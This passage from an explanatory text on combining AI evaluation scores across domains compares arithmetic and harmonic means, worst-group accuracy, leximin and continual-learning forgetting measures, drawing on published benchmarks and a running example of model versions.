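Economists had a long argument about the same trade-offs. The United Nations Development Programme ranks countries by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas from before and after a change in 2010, where $I_{LE}$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$ are the three rescaled indicators:

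$$H_{old}=\frac{I_{LE}+I_S+I_Y}{3}\qquad\qquad H_{new}=\left(I_{LE}\times I_S\times I_Y\right)^{1/3}$$

The old formula treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, and the new one relaxed that assumption. But *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) showed that the new formula also greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. An extra year of schooling was now worth many times its economic return.

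For example, suppose a poor country scores 0.5 for life expectancy and 0.2 for income. Under the old index, it needed a gain of 0.01 in its income score to offset a loss of 0.01 in its life expectancy score. Under the new one it needs only 0.004, because income is its weaker dimension. A rich country that scores 0.9 on both still needs 0.01. The new formula was meant to stop countries from trading one dimension for another, but it made it easier for the poorest countries to offset a loss in life expectancy with a gain in income.

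According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the reports that publish the index had never explicitly discussed how much income the index treats as equal to a year of life. Critics already thought this value was too low for poor countries, and the 2010 change lowered it further.

A second complaint was about the results. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), New York University's Development Research Institute changed only the formula and found that this substantially lowered the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A defence of the index, reposted by PelicanWeb, replied that a method should be judged by its principles, not by which region it makes look worse. That answers the complaint about Africa but not Ravallion's, which is about the principles.

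Ravallion proposed replacing the index with one from an existing family that has more reasonable exchange rates. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the rates are more sensible but finds the resulting country rankings less sensible. It traces both faults to assumptions that another index could drop. A score for AI models may have the same problem, so its designers should check the exchange rates and the rankings separately.

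### Editing facts and steering outputs

Researchers who edit individual facts stored in language models adopted the harmonic mean to expose edits that also change other facts. For instance, a crude edit meant to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris can also make it place other landmarks there.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, scored edited models by the harmonic mean of three measures. *Efficacy* is how often the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. *Generalization* is the same measure on reworded prompts. *Specificity* is how often the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected. The table shows results for GPT-J, an open model, with the arithmetic mean added for comparison.

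| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| ROME, their method | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning inserted the new facts almost perfectly but ruined nearly nine in ten of the neighbouring ones. An arithmetic mean would have made this look like a large improvement, whereas the harmonic score is barely above that of an unedited model, which is about right. The two means can also rank methods differently. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning has a higher arithmetic mean than a version that limits how far the parameters can move (76.1 against 72.7) but a lower harmonic score (65.1 against 66.9).

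The score is still used in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which applies many edits in sequence and counts a model as collapsed when its harmonic score falls to 60 or below. But if efficacy and generalization are perfect, specificity can fall to 33 before the score reaches 60. A separate limit on specificity would give an earlier warning.

*EngramEdit* (2026) instead combines the same three kinds of measure with an arithmetic mean, so a high score on one can fully offset a low score on another. It reports general abilities separately because none of the three measures captures damage outside the edited facts.

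*Moir* (2026) scores those general abilities with the harmonic mean of raw accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense, science questions, mathematics and coding. The stated reason is that a model that has lost one core ability is not "mostly preserved". In one of the paper's experiments, accuracy in school mathematics fell to 0.2%. If the other five scores were all 70%, the arithmetic mean would be 58% and the harmonic mean 1.2%.

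But with raw accuracy, the hardest test has the most influence, whether or not it matters most. If a model scores 30% in coding and 80% on every other test before the edit, a point in coding counts about seven times as much as a point on any other test. An evaluator who only wants to know what the edit damaged could divide each score by its value before the edit, so that every test starts at 1 and counts equally.

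Steering has a similar problem. It pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction to make its output express a concept, and pushing too hard produces nonsense. In AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, a language model rates each steered response for whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that expresses the concept strongly but makes no sense still scores low.

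*Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) steers explanations towards particular audiences and combines their specificity and factuality using a harmonic mean. Unlike AxBench, it averages each measure over all the explanations before taking the harmonic mean, which can hide failures. If half of a model's responses express the concept in unreadable text and the other half are readable but ignore the concept, every response fails on one quality. Taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging gives zero, while averaging first gives 50% for each quality and a harmonic mean of 50%.

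The steering paper reports no significance test for its harmonic mean, because it computes that mean from averages. Resampling the explanations and recalculating the harmonic mean each time would give a margin of error.

### Unlearning

The goal of unlearning is to remove particular information from a trained model without harming the rest of what it learned. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for unlearning methods, which start with models trained on facts about 200 invented authors and must make the models forget up to 20 of them. To check whether other knowledge was damaged, *TOFU* uses questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. For each group, it measures the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (ROUGE, a standard measure), and how strongly the model favours true answers over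 false ones.

*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers. Maini and colleagues rejected the arithmetic mean because they did not want low scores to be averaged out. They report forgetting separately, so a model cannot make up for poor utility by forgetting more.

The harmonic mean does expose total collapse. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older methods on *TOFU*. One of them, RMU, produced a model whose answers had almost no overlap with the correct ones. The model's utility score was zero, whereas an arithmetic mean of the same nine numbers would have been 0.19.

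In their results for another method, SimNPO, the harmonic mean hides a loss that the arithmetic mean reveals. After the model was trained to forget 5% of the authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones for authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.995 to 0.668. Yet its utility, the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, rose from 0.637 to 0.653, while their arithmetic mean fell from 0.711 to 0.682.

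Here again, a loss in a high score lowers the harmonic mean only slightly. The original model gave correct answers about real authors an average probability of only 0.409, so that score had a large influence on the harmonic mean. At the original scores, a gain in that probability cancels a loss about six times as large in the overlap for remembered authors. SimNPO raised the probability to 0.505, and other low scores rose too.

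Block and colleagues conclude that model utility is unreliable and replace it with the harmonic mean of the three overlap scores. On that measure, SimNPO falls from 0.948 to 0.786. They had a stake in the change, because their own method scores 0.900 on the new measure but falls below the original model on the old one (0.612 against 0.637). The figures for SimNPO are still convincing. The new measure works better mainly because its three components start at similar high levels (0.905 to 0.995). At those levels, the harmonic mean stays close to the arithmetic mean unless a component drops sharply.

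Some researchers then combine utility and forgetting into one number, and how they combine them can undo the protection against hidden losses. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean of the two scores. One method in its tests reduced the model's utility to 0.00 but scored 64.68 for forgetting, so it averaged 32.34. That was higher than the 18.17 average of a method that kept a utility of 36.34 but scored 0 for forgetting.

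*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) multiplies two losses, one for incomplete forgetting and one for reduced utility. The combined loss is zero, the best possible value, if either loss is zero, whereas a product of scores is at its worst if either score is zero. The original model therefore gets a combined loss of zero despite having forgotten nothing, because it has lost no utility. A model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data gets the same result. The paper uses the combined loss to choose among settings for a method, so it would need a separate check to rule out settings that do nothing.

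*OpenUnlearning* (2025) scores models by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy (whether an attacker could tell that the model once saw the data) and utility. It correctly gives the unchanged model a score of zero. The method GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for utility but only 0.003 for privacy. An arithmetic mean would have ranked it second of eight methods, but the harmonic mean ranked it last. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses much the same scheme but leaves privacy, the only component on which GradDiff scored badly, out of the final score.

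Such scores also depend on whether each component measures success. *R-TOFU* (2025), a version for models that write out their reasoning, scores forgetting by how little an answer resembles the correct one. *REDaCT* (2026) found that the "correct" answer to about 1% of the questions was a statement that no information was available, so a model that properly declined to answer scored close to zero for forgetting. No mean could fix that, because all three underlying similarity measures were wrong on the same questions. *TULIP* (2026) questions whether declining is the right response, since a model that had never seen the data would more likely give a plausible wrong answer.

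*OpenUnlearning* has a related problem with scoring its ideal model, which is retrained without the unwanted data and is, by definition, what unlearning is meant to produce. This model scores 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for utility, but only 0.31 for forgetting, because even a model that never saw the facts gives them some probability. Its overall score is 0.58. A method that forgot more than the ideal model, with 0.60 for forgetting and 0.90 for each of the others, would score 0.77 overall. Using any power mean assumes that a higher score is better in each domain. Where a particular level is best, evaluators have to score the distance from that level before taking a mean.

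## Worst-group accuracy and other worst-case rules

The strictest power mean is a model's lowest domain score. Under this rule, no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss in its weakest domain. Researchers mostly use it when the training data contain few examples of some people, places or situations, because a model can then fail badly on those cases and still have an excellent average.

### Testing on unfamiliar domains

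A model that detects tumours well at the hospitals that supplied its training images may do much worse at a hospital that stains its tissue slides differently. *Domain generalization* is the attempt to build models that cope with such changes. To measure progress, researchers train a model on some domains and test it on others.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, each divided into domains. The software hides one domain, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the hidden one. It repeats this for every domain and averages the accuracies. After training 45,900 neural networks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, was as good as the specialised methods. Ordinary training beat the best published averages on all four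 datasets where they made that comparison.

One of the four, VLCS, combines photographs from four collections.

| Hidden domain | Best earlier method | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| LabelMe | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| SUN | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| VOC | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| **Average** | **75.9** | **77.4** |

Ordinary training has the higher average but does 4.3 points worse in the weakest domain. The average is the right summary for predicting how well a model will do in a new domain from the same pool as the others, but it is less useful to someone whose photographs look like LabelMe's.

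*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from real applications, typically uses the average score when the test domains are new. It typically uses the score on the worst domain when the model has seen every domain in training but may be tested on them in different proportions.

Their satellite dataset shows how far the two can diverge. A model learned to classify land use from images taken before 2013. Its average accuracy fell from 59.7% on other images from those years to 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards, while its accuracy in Africa fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. Africa had been the model's second-best region of five, so the earlier results gave no reason to monitor it in particular.

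### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give the standard example of a hidden failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The background is therefore a *spurious cue*, which usually indicates the right answer but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird.

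Consider an imaginary classifier that looks only at the background.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

This classifier is right on 95% of the images, although it ignores the birds. *Worst-group accuracy* exposes it. In the notation of *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), where $\text{Acc}_g$ is the share of correct answers in group $g$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups,

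$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\text{Acc}_g$$

The imaginary classifier scores zero. The real network did better, averaging 97.3% on new images (weighted to match the training proportions), with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It had classified every training image correctly, so the weakness appeared only on new ones. The average could hardly have revealed it, because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and getting every one wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

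The minimum also provides a guarantee. Suppose the groups occur in future use with unknown shares $q_g$ that add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_{g} q_g\,\text{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \min_{g}\text{Acc}_g$$

If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when the mix of species inside the Waterbirds minority group changes. Most methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. One of them, PDE, had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data but fell by about 34.7%.

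### What the minimum allows

In the running example, the lowest scores are 50 for Base, 60 for A, 58 for B and 10 for C. Scoring by the minimum therefore puts C far behind the others. To beat Base, C would have to answer more than half of harmless requests, whereas 37% was enough under the harmonic mean.

But the minimum ranks A first, even though A's rate of answering harmless requests fell from 90% to 60%. Without that drop, A's minimum would have been 70, its score for resisting flattery. The first 20 points of the drop therefore did not affect its minimum, and the last 10 lowered it to 60, which was still higher than the minimums of Base and B.

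Any loss above the floor is free. Starting from Base, a developer could cut the other four domains to 50, a total loss of 100 points, without changing the minimum. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), which studies how to divide training data among groups, derives a formal version of this. If $p$ is one of the proportions in the training data and $a^*$ is the group with the lowest accuracy, then

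$$\frac{\partial\,\text{WGA}}{\partial p}=\frac{\partial\,\text{Acc}_{a^*}}{\partial p}$$

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the domain where the system is least accurate. Gains in other domains cannot offset a loss there, and a loss in another domain lowers the score only if that domain becomes the weakest.

The minimum guarantees a floor but still allows a gain in one domain to come with a loss in another. To protect A's 90% on harmless requests, a developer would need another rule, such as a limit on how far a score can fall below the baseline.

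Using the minimum also requires scores to mean the same thing in every domain. If evaluators replaced the easy questions in the instruction-following test with hard ones and Base's score on it dropped from 80 to 45, that domain alone would determine Base's overall score, even though Base had not changed.

### Toxic comments in *WILDS*

One *WILDS* dataset contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless comments just because they mention groups such as Black or gay people. An earlier competition on this data scored entries with a complex weighted combination of several measures. After consulting the dataset's creators, Koh and colleagues replaced that combination with worst-group accuracy.

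Their main reason was simplicity. They also thought some of the old measures could mislead. Those measures scored how well a classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones within each demographic group, which assumes the classifier can use a different threshold for each group.

The new score covers 16 groups because it separates the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic ones. Combining them could hide low accuracy on toxic comments. In one set of models, accuracy on comments that mention Christians was 92.6% for non-toxic comments and 69.2% for toxic ones. The non-toxic comments are nearly ten times as common, so the combined accuracy would be about 90%, even though the models missed about three in ten toxic comments.

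With ordinary training, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy to 89.8%.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler metric treats a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one as equally bad, and that some groups may be harder than others, for instance because human raters disagree more about them. The old weights were hard to interpret, but they let every identity affect the result, whereas the minimum normally depends on only one of the 16 groups.

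### Averaging the worst few, and breaking ties

Softer rules let more than one domain affect the score. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues treat each reviewer as a separate domain and report the 10th percentile of the model's accuracy across reviewers. This prevents a single unusual reviewer from deciding the result, but accuracy for reviewers below the 10th percentile can fall further without changing it.

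The mean of the worst fraction of domains counts those failures. If evaluators average the two lowest of the five scores in the running example, Base gets 55, A 65, B 62 and C 40. Unlike the minimum, this rule lets a gain in the second-weakest domain offset an equal loss in the weakest. C would overtake Base if it answered more than 40% of harmless requests, whereas under the minimum it would need to answer more than 50%.

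*Leximin* instead breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Suppose a change to Base cuts its rate of answering harmless requests from 90% to 60% and has no other effect. The minimum stays at 50, so the minimum rule rates the two models equally. From lowest to highest, the damaged model scores 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80, while Base scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Leximin ranks Base higher because its third-lowest score is higher.

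This protection applies only when the lowest scores tie, though. If the damaged model also gained one point in refusing harmful requests, its lowest score would be 51 and leximin would rank it above Base. Measured scores seldom tie exactly, so leximin usually ranks models the same way as the minimum.

Treating close scores as ties would let the other domains affect the ranking more often, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of up to 2 points count as ties, and in two domains the first model scores 50 and 90, the second 52 and 80, and the third 54 and 70. The first beats the second because their lower scores tie and 90 is above 80. The second beats the third in the same way. But the third beats the first, because its lower score is 4 points higher.

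None of these rules prefers B to A, because A's sorted scores are higher at every position, as the previous section showed.

### Accuracy and precision

In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on test data with equal numbers from each group, but lower worst-case precision. A label's precision is the share of a model's uses of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label.

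In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 30 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 38 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 60% on the ill and 96% on the healthy. A second model detects 45 of the ill but wrongly flags 95 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 90% on both groups. The second model raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 90% but lowers precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, from 44% to 32%. A hospital with few specialists to check the flagged patients might reasonably prefer the first model.

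Yang and colleagues conclude that worst-group accuracy should not be the only measure, particularly in medicine. They also compared several rules for deciding when to stop training against an ideal rule that always picked the point of highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 15 points lower than under the ideal rule when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy. It averaged 1.8 points lower when training stopped at the peak of the lowest accuracy for any class, a rule that does not require group labels.

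Later work found that the measure used inside each group matters too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined groups defined by combinations of demographic traits. One method, which adjusts a model's decisions after training, lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points. The loss was 3.2 points when the paper used *balanced accuracy*, which averages a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative ones. The paper treats the smaller figure as the conservative reading. The method could therefore look harmful or nearly harmless if an auditor reported only one of these figures.

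### Noise

The minimum of several noisy scores tends to be too low, because the lowest score is often one with a large negative error. If five domains are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the expected minimum is 1.16 standard errors below their true level. The gap grows to 1.54 standard errors with ten domains and about 2.3 with 64.

Sampling noise tends to push a model's lowest measured score below its lowest true score, and the gap tends to be larger for models that are equally good in every domain. Suppose a model's true score is 90 in each of five domains, with 250 test prompts per domain. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the model's expected minimum is about 87.8. A second model has a true score of 88.5 in one domain and 99 in the other four. Its weakest domain nearly always scores lowest, so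 its expected minimum is about 88.5, which is higher than the first model's even though its true minimum is lower. Adding domains also lowers the expected minimum of a model that hasn't changed, so minimums taken over different numbers of domains aren't comparable.

In the running example, the lowest scores of A (60) and B (58) each have a standard error of about 3 points on tests of 250 prompts, so noise would put B ahead in roughly a third of repeated tests.

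Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied the effect of adding groups. They redrew photographs of birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in various visual styles, and treated each combination of subject and style as a group, so two subjects and two styles make four groups, and eight of each make 64. They estimate that the expected minimum over $n$ groups lies $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations below the mean, using the natural logarithm. This is an approximation for large $n$. For five groups it gives 1.79, well above the exact value of 1.16.

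They then compared ways of choosing training settings for a method that discards data until all groups are the same size. One was to pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and another was to use the highest mean accuracy over the three worst groups. With 64 groups, the second way gave higher worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets, including 94.2% compared with 84.2% on bird images. With 16 groups, it did so on only three.

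Even plain accuracy was a better guide than worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets with 64 groups, though three of the differences were only about a point. So a developer who cares about the worst group may still do better selecting models by a steadier score and saving worst-group accuracy for the final report.

More test data reduces the bias, because quadrupling the size of a test halves its standard error. Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the comment test set, merged small identity groups into larger ones and averaged over five training runs instead of their usual three. The smallest group still has 520 comments, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points.

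### How the groups are drawn

Merging groups to reduce noise can hide the failures that worst-group accuracy is meant to find. Koh and colleagues put comments that mention Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and several others into a single "other religions" group. If a classifier did badly only on comments about Hindus, the group's accuracy might barely drop. Koh and colleagues also warn that a model may do poorly on comments that mention several identities at once, but their dataset has too few such comments to measure its accuracy on them reliably.

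Splitting the groups into smaller ones exposes such failures but makes the results noisy again. In the fairness audit, the worst-off group changed in more than half of the comparisons between ordinarily trained models that differed only in their random seed. A developer who tried to improve performance on the lowest-scoring group would therefore often choose the wrong group.

Imperfect groups can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where a model had to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. They trained the model to do well on its worst group, but defined the groups without the gender label. They used hair colour, lipstick and four irrelevant labels, such as whether the person wore glasses, which made 64 groups. The model's worst accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when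 the correct gender label was used and 37.8% with ordinary training.

A group can also be missing from the training data. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train on three of the four Waterbirds groups and test on all four. If they withhold waterbirds on land, ordinary training on the combinations of bird and background would give that combination a probability of zero. They prove that a model can work out the missing group from the other three if bird and background contribute to the image in separable ways, which they define mathematically. The calculation takes landbirds on land, subtracts landbirds on water and adds waterbirds on water. It needs examples of every kind of bird and every kind of background, so it does not work for a background the model has never seen.

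### The levelling-down objection

A rule that rewards equality can reward making a model worse in some domains and better in none. Suppose evaluators scored models by the gap between their best and worst domains. A model that scored 50 in all five domains would get a perfect result, although it is worse than Base in four and better in none. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

The levelling-down objection applies only partly to the minimum, which gives this model 50, the same as Base, and so neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. Leximin does penalise it and ranks Base higher. But a model that scored 51 in every domain would beat Base under both rules, even though its average would be 19 points lower. The main dispute is over how much the better domains should lose for a small gain in the worst one.

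In published experiments, the loss has usually been much smaller than that. Sagawa and colleagues used a training method called group DRO, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the groups with the largest errors. The table compares it with ordinary training on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

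| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photographs | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The new model's 3.5-point loss in average accuracy on Waterbirds affects more birds than its 27.7-point gain in the worst group, waterbirds on land. Out of 1,000 birds in the training proportions, the model makes 35 more mistakes overall, while only about 12 of the birds are in that group. The trade makes sense if future images may contain many more of these birds, or if mistakes about them are especially serious, but it makes little sense if the proportions will stay the same and all mistakes matter equally.

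Sagawa and colleagues also found that simply giving small groups more weight on MultiNLI produced an average accuracy of 81.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, both lower than with ordinary training. A score based on the minimum correctly falls in this case.

Worst-group accuracy can sometimes rise without lowering the average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. They retrained 0.016% of its parameters, using an objective like group DRO's with groups estimated from the data. Across five datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and the equally weighted average across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%.

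Their worst-group figure is itself an average, however. For each attribute, such as sex, they form four groups by combining it with the outcome to be predicted, and take the lowest accuracy. They then average these minimums over the set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\min_{g}a_{A,g}$$

Here $a_{A,g}$ is the accuracy in group $g$ for attribute $A$. A gain for one attribute can therefore offset a loss for another, and averaging over datasets has the same effect. In a test that predicted people's incomes in three US states, the three-state average of this figure rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%, and the average over groups fell there too, from 83.0% to 80.0%. Each state had its own adapted model, so keeping the original model in Massachusetts would have avoided the loss there without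 reducing the gains in Arizona and Michigan.

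## Backward transfer and forgetting in continual learning

Worst-group accuracy misses most of A's 30-point fall in answering harmless requests because it uses only the new model's scores. Researchers in *continual learning* measure such falls directly. They train one model on a series of tasks, usually with little or no access to data from earlier tasks, and the model tends to lose old skills as it acquires new ones. They call a large loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

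### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a scoring method that later papers still use. Each time the model finishes training on a task, they test it on all $T$ tasks. The results form the *accuracy matrix* $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. In this invented example, an untrained network scores 10 on every task.

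| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 86 | 70 | 25 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 74 | 91 |

The diagonal (80, 70, 91) holds the score on each task just after the model learned it. Scores below the diagonal come from later in training, and scores above it come from before the model had trained on that task.

*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the last row. *Backward transfer* is the average change on the old tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of training:

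$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}\qquad\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

In the example, final average accuracy is 75. Accuracy fell by 20 points on task 1 and rose by 4 on task 2, so backward transfer is −8.

*Forward transfer* measures how much earlier training helps on a task the model has not yet trained on. If $\bar b_i$ is the untrained network's accuracy on task $i$, then

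$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-\bar b_i\right)$$

This gives 12.5, the average of 10 points on task 2 and 15 on task 3.

*Forgetting* can also start from the best earlier score instead of the score just after learning:

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j\le i<T}R_{i,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

The score on task 1 peaked at 86, so it fell by 26 points. The score on task 2 rose by 4, so the average drop is 11 points. Backward transfer shows a smaller loss because it doesn't count the 6 points that the model gained on task 1 and then lost.

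Final average accuracy and backward transfer are closely related:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{i,i}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

The first term is the average score just after learning, which is 80.3 in the example. Backward transfer leaves that term out, so a model that learned its tasks well can have the same backward transfer as one that barely learned them.

### One name, several formulas

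Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, test image classifiers on photographs from ten successive periods between 2004 and 2014. They define backward transfer as the average of all the scores below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, study software that sorts malicious programs into families. They subtract the score just after learning, but average the change after every later task instead of only at the end. On the example matrix, the three formulas give very different results.

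| Formula for "backward transfer" | What it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Change on old tasks by the end | −8 |
| Asadi and colleagues | Change on old tasks after each later task | −3.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on old tasks after each later task | 73.3 |

In one test, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on the first period and never updated it. Its backward transfer was 87.9% by their formula but would be zero by the original one, because the classifier never changed. They also describe Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's average accuracy as the average of the diagonal, although the 2017 formula averages the last row.

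Forward transfer has the same problem. Asadi and colleagues average the raw scores above the diagonal and report a forward transfer of about 0.91 for their method on a Windows dataset where the task is to classify programs as malicious or benign. Random guessing would score 0.5 by that formula and about zero by the original one.

### Little learned, little to forget

In the running example, honesty and refusing harmful requests can stand for the new tasks, and the three guard domains can stand for the old ones. Base's scores are the starting point.

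| Change from Base | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests | 0 | −30 | 0 | −80 |
| Resisting flattery | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Following instructions | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Backward transfer** | **0** | **−10** | **+2** | **−26.7** |

Backward transfer ranks B first and C last. No level-based rule that treats the domains alike ranks B first. But Base ranks second, ahead of A, even though it did not change, because backward transfer does not count A's gains of 35 points in honesty and 40 in refusing harmful requests.

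Published comparisons contain milder cases. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. One of their baselines was a separate small network for each task, so learning a new task could not affect an old one. It had a backward transfer of zero and a final average accuracy of 56%. A network that shared everything except its first layer had a backward transfer of −2 points, so it would rank below the separate networks on that measure alone, even though its accuracy was 76%.

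Asadi and colleagues compared methods on 100 families of Android malware, introduced over 11 tasks. LwF averaged 10.6% accuracy and MalCL averaged 59.0%. Yet LwF had slightly better backward transfer (−0.163 against −0.175), probably because it had much less accuracy to lose.

Better training can make backward transfer worse. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained their method, GEM, with five passes through each task's data instead of one, its final average accuracy rose from 86% to 89%, but its backward transfer fell from +5 points to −2. Backward transfer is measured from the score just after learning each task, so the average of those scores must have risen from about 81% to about 91%, which left less room for later improvement and more to lose. A developer could therefore inflate backward transfer by training too briefly on each task at first and completing the training later.

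Measuring forgetting from the best earlier score catches an improvement that the model later loses, but it still rewards a developer who holds an improvement back until the last stage. It also exaggerates losses when scores are noisy, because the best of several scores tends to be higher than the model's true score. If a model's true score stays the same through five earlier tests and a final one, each with fresh questions and a standard error of 1.9 points, the model will appear to have lost about 2.2 points on average.

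Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, argued that if ordinary training cannot fit even a single task well, researchers cannot separate forgetting from a failure to learn. They therefore made 50 passes through each task's data on one set of photographs and 100 on a harder one, whereas some earlier work had allowed a single pass.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend using backward transfer, along with forward transfer, to choose between models with similar final average accuracy. In the running example, A averages 79 and B averages 74. If these averages count as similar, B wins because its backward transfer is higher; otherwise, A wins.

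### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose A had also gained 15 points in resisting flattery and 15 in following instructions. The changes on its old tasks would be −30, +15 and +15, so its backward transfer would be zero. A would then tie with the untouched Base, even though its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 30 points. Like a plain average, backward transfer lets a gain on one old task cancel an equal loss on another.

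GEM is stricter than the score its inventors used to judge it. It stores some examples from each earlier task and, before every update, checks whether the update would make the model worse on any of them. If $g$ is the gradient of the error on the new examples and $g_k$ is the gradient on the stored examples from task $k$, GEM requires

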